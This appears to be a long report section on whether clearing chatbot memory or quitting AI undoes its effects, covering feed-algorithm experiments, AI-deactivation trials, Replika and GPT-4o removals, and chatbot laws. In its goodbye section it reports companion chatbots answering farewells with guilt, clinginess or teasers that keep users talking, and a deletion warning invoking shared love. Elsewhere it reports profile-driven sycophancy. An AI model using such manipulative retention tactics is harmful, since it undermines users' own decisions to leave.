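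Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who may confirm things more readily than people do. In a pilot with eight people, the model inferred more new facts about every participant when memory was on. In the main simulation, though, this difference took many sessions to appear, and at first the model sometimes inferred more with memory off. Turning memory off after a reset would therefore slow the rebuilding of the user's profile but not stop it, because the saved chats alone reveal a good deal.

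Companies could slow it further by telling the assistant not to state or assume personal facts unless the user raises them. When Kaneko and colleagues did this, a model could infer only about as much from the record as it could without memory. The replies remained just as helpful and mostly kept their continuity with earlier sessions.

### What a successful deletion achieves

The clearest benefit is privacy. A chatbot that no longer has Maya's medical history can't reveal it to someone else who uses her account or include it in an email it sends for her. This benefit lasts even if she starts using the chatbot again the next day, as long as she doesn't repeat what she wanted to remove. The chatbot may infer her country within a week, but it is unlikely to reconstruct the details of an old quarrel unless she or a connected app supplies them.

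Deleting the memory also stops the chatbot from tailoring its replies to old information. It no longer treats a hobby she gave up as current, and it loses any false assumptions it had stored about her. If a stored profile was making it more likely to agree with her, that effect ends until a new profile builds up. But if she describes Tom's cancelled lunch exactly as she did last spring, the cleared chatbot may well take her side again.

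## Do users change back when the personalisation or the chatbot is taken away?

The few experiments that exist suggest that users change back only in part. Social media users who switched off an algorithmic feed kept their political views. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, though few of them had been using AI mainly for company. Accounts from people who tried to quit, and from people whose favourite chatbot disappeared, suggest that users can stay attached to a chatbot after losing access to it.

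### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social network X offered two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some of them and add posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked independently of X. They randomly assigned US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

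The researchers knew which feed each person had been using, so they could run two experiments at once. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed had to switch it off. The table compares those who switched with those who kept the same feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
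|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points (not significant) |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
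| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Combined index of political attitudes | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |

The last column shows that switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on. If it had, the numbers would be similar in size but opposite in sign. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of reversal, because three times as many people took part in that half of the study. The published figures imply a 95% range of about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations for the combined index, which rules out a reversal close to 0.12.

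The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or their well-being. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Attitudes seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare party groups reliably.

To find out why the effect was one-sided, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The algorithm showed about a fifth more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. People who had just switched the algorithm on also began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's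 chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so the 60% figure is imprecise.

The user's own choices, including those the algorithm prompted, therefore remain after the algorithm is switched off. In the invented example, Maya's taste in news recovered once she stopped seeing sensational stories. The X users kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, so the experiment can't show whether their views would have drifted back if those posts had stopped.

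Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the lack of reversal is inferred from two different groups of people. Those who had been using the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. The one-sided pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

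The result also changes how to read an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. That study only tested switching the algorithm off, which did nothing on X either, so it doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had no political influence. They may have had none, but nobody tested switching them on. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and became less politically polarised. This fits their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

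### What carries over from feeds to chatbots

An adaptive system can influence a user's choices in ways that a reset doesn't undo. Maya's decisions to leave her running club and stop answering her friend would still affect her daily life after a reset, much as the accounts people had followed continued to shape their feeds.

Other features of the X experiment apply less well to chatbots. A chatbot has no list of followed accounts to bring back its old material, so after a reset Maya would hear its view of Tom again only if she raised the subject. X's algorithm also combined matching posts to each user with showing more conservative posts to Democrats and non-Democrats alike. Switching it off removed both, so the experiment doesn't isolate personalisation, whereas clearing a chatbot's memory would remove only the personalisation.

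Maya would also bring her own expectations to a cleared chatbot. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports on people who already had an AI companion and then used a generic chatbot for a study. Their view of their companion strongly predicted their view of the generic chatbot, even though it was not designed for companionship. This is a correlation, and someone inclined to treat one program as a person would probably treat another the same way. But it suggests that people with years of experience with one chatbot carry expectations from it into a blank one.

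### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

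About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Even so, those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. That means a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the comparison group about 53% of the time.

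They also saw other people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). The gap between the two groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Their working time, mood and general well-being didn't change.

The participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT as they normally would. About 8% of those who abstained described turning to people for help like this, and 19% described seeking more contact in general, while 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. People who can ask an assistant every small question may lose many of their reasons to talk to each other.

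The French trial by Fréget and colleagues found the same relationship in the other direction: people assigned to have personal conversations with AI became lonelier. The two experiments suggest that some of the loneliness associated with chatbots is reversible. They don't show that it reverses completely, because Zhao and colleagues had no group of people who had never used AI.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, with everyone free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely. The difference was now 0.16 standard deviations, but the margins of error are wide enough that it may not have grown. The group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not when their two weeks ended. Renewed friendships could explain why the benefit lasted after AI returned, just as a followed account can prolong an algorithm's influence.

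These results are weaker because the two groups dropped out at different rates. People who abstained for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71. In the abstaining group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the comparison group. If the people who dropped out of the comparison group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates after adjusting for what they knew about the people who left, but they couldn't adjust for reasons they didn't measure. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have expected to feel better for it.

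People who had used AI for longer gained more from the break, but the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference. This would make sense if AI gradually takes over routines that once involved other people. But the researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who would have found it hardest to stop.

### Habit and failures of self-control

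Whether a break from a chatbot helps someone use it less afterwards depends on why they were using it so much. *Digital Addiction* (2022), a study of phone use by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, distinguishes two causes of heavy use. One is habit formation, in which using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is self-control problems, in which people use an app more than they planned to.

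One experiment tested separately for habit and self-control problems in social media use. The researchers paid some people to cut down for a limited time, and those people kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which is a sign of habit. They gave others a tool to limit their own future use. Many set limits, and their use fell. This is a sign of self-control problems, because people without them would have no reason to restrict themselves.

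An invented example shows why habit and failure to keep to a plan respond differently to a break. Suppose that Maya spends 40 minutes with a chatbot each evening, that 15 of those minutes come from habit, and that two weeks away would halve the habit. She would return at about 32 minutes and then slowly climb back. Suppose instead that she plans to stop after 20 minutes every evening but always continues to 40. Two weeks away would change neither her plan nor her tendency to break it, so she would be back at 40 on the first evening. She would do better with a limit set in the morning that she couldn't easily remove at night.

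Compulsive use involves a self-control problem by definition, so a break alone may do the least for the people who most need help, unless habit is also a large part of their problem.

The deactivation experiment found mixed evidence on whether people used AI less afterwards. Two weeks after it ended, those who had abstained for 14 days reported spending less time on AI than the comparison group (by 0.43 standard deviations), which would suggest a weakened habit. But the ChatGPT activity records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time.

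People who have just spent two weeks avoiding AI may want to believe they have cut down, but the records don't show that they are wrong. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either a fall as large as the one people reported or a rise. The records also cover only ChatGPT, so they would miss any change in the use of other assistants.

Problematic use fell in both groups. It fell 0.12 standard deviations further in the two-week group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). It is therefore unclear whether a two-week break reduces compulsive use, particularly since the researchers had not recruited people who had a problem.

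People new to companion chatbots don't always form a habit of using them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games every day, and contacted them again four weeks after the study ended. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had used the chatbot again and only six were still using it, while 40 had carried on with the word games. This is weak evidence about people who choose to use a companion chatbot themselves, because the participants were assigned to it.

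### What people who try to quit report

The Reddit studies cover people who sought out a chatbot and then struggled to leave it. Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which users said whether a way of quitting had helped. The most common method was to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app or the account. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop.

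Deleting an account is a thorough system reset, at least from the user's point of view, because it removes the history, memory and characters together. These entries show that the urge to use a chatbot can persist afterwards. Two users dreamed about using a chatbot while they were trying to quit, and one woke up thinking they had broken their streak.

Replacing the chatbot with something similar seemed to work better. Among users whose problem was escapist roleplay, 18 of the 19 entries about other creative outlets or hobbies described them as helpful. Some wrote their stories down or joined roleplay groups with other people. One suggested taking up whatever the characters did, so that someone whose characters were chefs might try cooking.

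Spending more time with people helped a different group. Of the seven users who tried it, all four who had treated the chatbot as a companion said it helped, while all three who had used it for escapist roleplay said it didn't. This makes sense if each kind of user needs a replacement for what the chatbot provided. If the remedy worked equally well for both types, a split this clean in the expected direction would occur by chance 1 time in 35. But the researchers compared several remedies across several types of user, so one striking pattern among seven people is not good evidence, though it is worth testing in a trial.

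In the first Drexel study, Namvarpour and colleagues found similar cycles among teenagers. Some had repeatedly deleted and reinstalled Character.AI, and one reinstalled it whenever they felt low. A low mood can be a cue, just as a seat on the train can, and deleting the app doesn't remove that cue. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used the site less once they had a new relationship, new friends or other priorities, some without having decided to stop. In another 17 posts, teenagers said they lost interest because new filters had made the conversations dull.

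Zhu and colleagues used a language model to sort posts by theme and classed 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. Some writers described rebuilding their routines through exercise and time with other people, while others were still distressed after stopping chatbot use.

These accounts have the same limits as the other Reddit evidence, so they can't show how often quitting succeeds. They probably overstate how hard it is for the average user to quit. Nobody checked whether the users who said they had quit were still away from the chatbot a year later.

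### When the company takes the chatbot away

Users sometimes lose part of a chatbot without choosing to. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide, and chatbots that had flirted with users began telling them to change the subject.

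De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were posting more overall, so the share of posts that were negative is more informative. That share rose from roughly a quarter to 38%, and it stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the data end at the close of February. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it.

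The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. Sixty explicitly linked the writer's sadness to changes in their Replika, and 40 described having lost it altogether. The app still worked and the company had not announced any deletion of users' histories, but the chatbot behaved differently towards them.

In late March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. The Reddit data end too soon to show whether this helped, so De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea with an imaginary update. They asked 320 users of companion apps to rate how much they would mourn after the update, from 0 to 100. The average was 51 if the update turned their companion cold, 39 if the company also offered a way back to the old version, and 8 among people who imagined an update that changed nothing. So even when people could undo the change,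 they expected to mourn more than if it had never happened. These are predictions about an imagined event, and people often misjudge how they will react.

OpenAI similarly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time was in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In its January 2026 notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had needed more time to adapt and had preferred the older model's conversational style. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks after the notice.

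*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, from only 381 accounts, about the first removal of GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many of the writers also resented having no choice.

A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers both removals. It used a language model to sort 61,846 posts collected from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement and then declined gradually. The decline may mean that people recovered, or that they gave up on changing OpenAI's mind. Only 2.3% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

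Replacing a model is the reverse of resetting its memory, because it changes the behaviour that all users share, while saved memories can stay in each user's account. If people had been attached mainly to being remembered, a new model with the same memories should have satisfied many of them. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history. These categories overlap, since trust and continuity must also depend partly on memory. Still, the figures are consistent with the trials in which a warm manner affected people far more than memory did.

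Clearing a chatbot's memory may therefore do little to loosen a user's attachment. She would lose the shared history, but the chatbot would still talk to her in the same way, which may be most of what she is attached to. If she misses the history, she can supply it again. After Soulmate, another companion app, closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, according to research cited by Lai.

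The protesters were a small and unusually committed group. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Most users evidently moved to newer models without trouble, although 0.1% is 100,000 of every 100 million users.

In their later study of teenagers' posts, Namvarpour and colleagues found that some of those affected by age restrictions on companion chatbots felt they had lost a way of coping. They asked for time to adjust and for a replacement. Several didn't object to restrictions as such, but wanted rules that would block sexual content without ending emotional support or creative writing. Removing a chatbot ends exposure to it but doesn't address whatever the person was using it to cope with.

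### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have cleared a chatbot's memory for a random subset of its long-standing users and then tracked what they wanted. Trials by Akbulut et al. and Kirk et al. varied memory, but in chatbots that were new to the participants. Akbulut et al. also asked whether people regretted what they had shared or decided, and found no clear difference between the personalised groups and the other participants, though people had only five days to develop regrets.

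In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants made that choice straight after the conversation, so the researchers also worked with OpenAI on a month-long study of daily use. That design shows how a preference might form, but not whether it goes away.

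A suitable experiment would extend the earlier idea of switching memory off for a random half of long-standing users. Adding a break from the chatbot gives four groups:

| | Keep using the chatbot | Stop for a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory left alone** | Ordinary use | Effect of a break |
| **Memory cleared** | Effect of a system reset | Effect of both together |

The researchers would ask people about topics the chatbot had influenced and topics it had never discussed with them. They would also observe some real choices, such as whether people took a problem to a friend or to the chatbot. They would need to continue for months after the break and track how quickly each cleared profile filled up again, because a reset that lasts a week is unlikely to change much.

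Such an experiment would have to be large. If clearing the memory had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the change in loneliness after two weeks without AI, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring everyone several times would reduce that number.

Recruitment might be the hardest part of testing this. People who value a long history with a chatbot would be reluctant to let researchers delete it, so volunteers might be the least attached users. Offering to restore a saved copy at the end would make attached users easier to recruit, but participants who knew they would get their old chatbot back may have less reason to get used to life without it.

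## What makes a chatbot hard to leave, and what helps?

Chatbots are hard to leave partly because of how the products work. A companion app may answer a goodbye with a plea to stay, and closing an account can delete years of conversation. Companies could remove some of these obstacles, and lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots, but researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on people who want to stop.

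### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which they don't do with most apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, and the app can reply before they do.

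To see how companion apps use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six of them. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers counted a reply to the goodbye as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. They found that 59% of replies were manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

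The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. The audit can't show that anyone designed these replies to keep people online. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will probably object to a goodbye. Still, the result for Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to respond this way.

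The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

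| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in roleplay | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
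| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint that Jessie had something more to say worked best, and people stayed because they were curious. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change how much people expected to enjoy talking further. The researchers also read 250 conversations where people had replied to one of the manipulative messages. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and 43% of people answered politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

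Clingy or forceful replies made people want to abandon the app. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, did not, so a company may be able to use it without losing much goodwill.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 82 extra seconds. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so many may have had no pressing reason to go. Someone trying to log off at midnight would face the same kind of reply every night, and no experiment has tracked how that affects her use.

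### What a user loses by closing the account

In 2025, Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, chats and posts, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", as quoted by Shen and colleagues. Users need to know that deletion is permanent, and a warning can tell them so without appealing to love.

The losses are real, though. Maya would lose a year of context, and a roleplay user may have spent months building a story. In their later study of teenagers' posts, Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers could feel guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew a companion was artificial. They recommend letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere, and giving them emotional as well as technical support when they leave.

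Some people delete the app but leave the account open, which keeps their history but leaves it with a company that could go bankrupt or sell its platform. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On 2 December it announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects them to close around the end of the month.

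Character.AI will transfer adults' accounts, characters and chat histories to the buyer so that people can keep using them. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale of users' data. That data included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Character.AI now says no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer.

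*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price. The contract called for a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's privacy promises would expire when the sale closed, and the contract set no privacy or safety rules for afterwards. Smirks and Pangs has since said it will maintain high standards. Unless the court decides otherwise, the buyer may hold the conversations of someone who quit last year by deleting only the app.

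### What each remedy could change

**Break reminders** interrupt a session, so they could weaken a habit, but they don't change the chatbot's record of the user or how the model behaves. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. No published trial appears to show that they reduce compulsive chatbot use. They can also come too late. The man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours a day with them, so a reminder after three hours would not have reached him.

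Some reminders also tell people that they are talking to a machine. UBC's researchers recommend these because some users find chatbots so convincing that they don't realise this. The reminder adds nothing for people who already know, and it could hurt those who are isolated. Someone who confides in a chatbot at night because nobody else is available could feel more alone after seeing the reminder, which doesn't offer them anyone to talk to. It might also interrupt them while they are describing a crisis.

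An abrupt cut-off could be worse because it removes both companionship and a way of coping, as some teenagers said when age restrictions took effect. People in the trial of two weeks without AI benefited on average, but most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is little reassurance about people who rely on a chatbot for companionship or coping. How often reminders or cut-offs cause harm is unknown. A company could reduce the risk by warning users in advance, letting them finish a conversation, and directing them to human support.

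**Time limits** are meant for people who use a chatbot for longer than they planned. The best reason to expect them to work is that self-imposed limits have worked on social media. However, a person who reaches her limit on one chatbot can open another, and a limit she can cancel with one tap is little better than a reminder.

**Temporary chats** keep a conversation out of the record. They could stop a chatbot from bringing up an old quarrel or agreeing with Maya because of a stored profile. But she has to choose a temporary chat each time, and they don't change the model's general manner or her habit of opening the app.

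**Keeping memory off by default** would mainly protect the privacy of people who never look at the settings, and anyone who wanted memory could turn it on. Judging by the two trials that varied memory, this default would probably do little to reduce a chatbot's appeal to new users. It might make some models less sycophantic.

**Moving a profile to another assistant** makes it easier to leave a company. Participants in the hidden-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues showed that a basic transfer is already practical. But any mistakes in the profile move with it, and the old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it. For someone trying to give up chatbots altogether, an easy transfer could be a way to relapse.

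**Training models to be less relationship-seeking** changes how the chatbot behaves for every user, including those who have just cleared its memory. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a colder model would create less attachment and be about as helpful, but that people would find it less engaging, so businesses have a reason not to make the change. A sudden change can also distress people who are already attached, as happened at Replika. Introducing it gradually, or only for new users, might avoid some of that distress.

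Companies have started to measure emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it then reported, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It also said that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship.

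These figures depend on each company's own definitions and automated classifiers. OpenAI's test scores the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether people became less reliant on ChatGPT. Anthropic's figure counts conversations, so a few people who confide in Claude every night could account for many of them. Neither company reported how many users had tried to cut down and failed.

### What the law requires

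In the United States, states have taken the lead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced this year. The table compares two California laws and one New York law with a European rule on feeds and a Chinese draft.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires | Does it let users reset the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots; the break reminder is only for known minors | A break reminder every three hours; a suicide-prevention protocol for all users | No |
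| California, SB 1119 | Companion chatbots used by children | Default limits on time and memory, which only a parent can change | Limits memory, but is not a general right to a reset |
| New York, AI companion law | Users of any age | A notice at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human; a suicide-prevention protocol | No |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Lets users switch profiling off |
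| China, draft measures of December 2025 | Human-like AI services offered to the public | A reminder after two hours; an easy way to exit | Lets users delete their chat history |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. This could include a general assistant with memory, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Its core requirements took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The law doesn't require break reminders for adults, and companies must tell them that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.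 From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how many users struggle to stop using the chatbot.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Raine had received tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI nonetheless supported the law.

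Besides requiring notices, the law turns notifications off by default and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a summary the law's sponsors published before the signing. These include excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that fosters reliance or isolates children from family and friends. Families can sue over some violations. Adults may notice the effects too, because companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

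New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires a notice but no suggestion to take a break. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) lists three features of an AI companion: it retains information to personalise conversations and keep the user engaged, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these features with "and", a company might argue that a companion with no memory falls outside the law, even if it is warm and absorbing.

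The European rule was written for feeds and doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot's memory. It lets people opt out of profiling that shapes what they see next, but in the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on people's attitudes. The EU's data protection law comes closer to giving people a right to reset a system, because it lets them demand that their personal data be erased in many cases. The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design.

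China's draft is the only one of the five measures that deals directly with users saying goodbye. It would require a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which would rule out most of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The final rules may differ.

### Should adults be protected from absorbing products?

Adults spend whole weekends on novels, chess and video games, and few people think the state should interrupt them. Many also value a chatbot that remembers them. A housebound widow may be glad of one that remembers her husband's name and asks about her garden, and she could reasonably resent being reminded every three hours that it isn't human. She hasn't lost control of her use, so a law that made her chatbot colder or wiped its memory would take away something she values because other people use theirs badly.

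Many people use apps more than they think they should, and the social media users who set limits on themselves evidently expected to do so. The goodbye experiments also suggest that extra time on an app doesn't always mean people enjoy it. If someone has decided to stop, helping her do so respects her choice at least as much as leaving her alone does.

This favours measures that help people carry out their own decisions. A chatbot could end the conversation when a user says goodbye, and a company could let users set limits that they can't cancel on impulse. Users could also delete an account in one step, without seeing a message about the love they would lose. The widow could ignore all of these measures and keep her companion as it is.

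Such measures don't help people who don't want to stop, including those who lost the wish to stop through using the chatbot. California lets parents decide for a child, but deciding for an adult would require someone who judges her interests better than she does.
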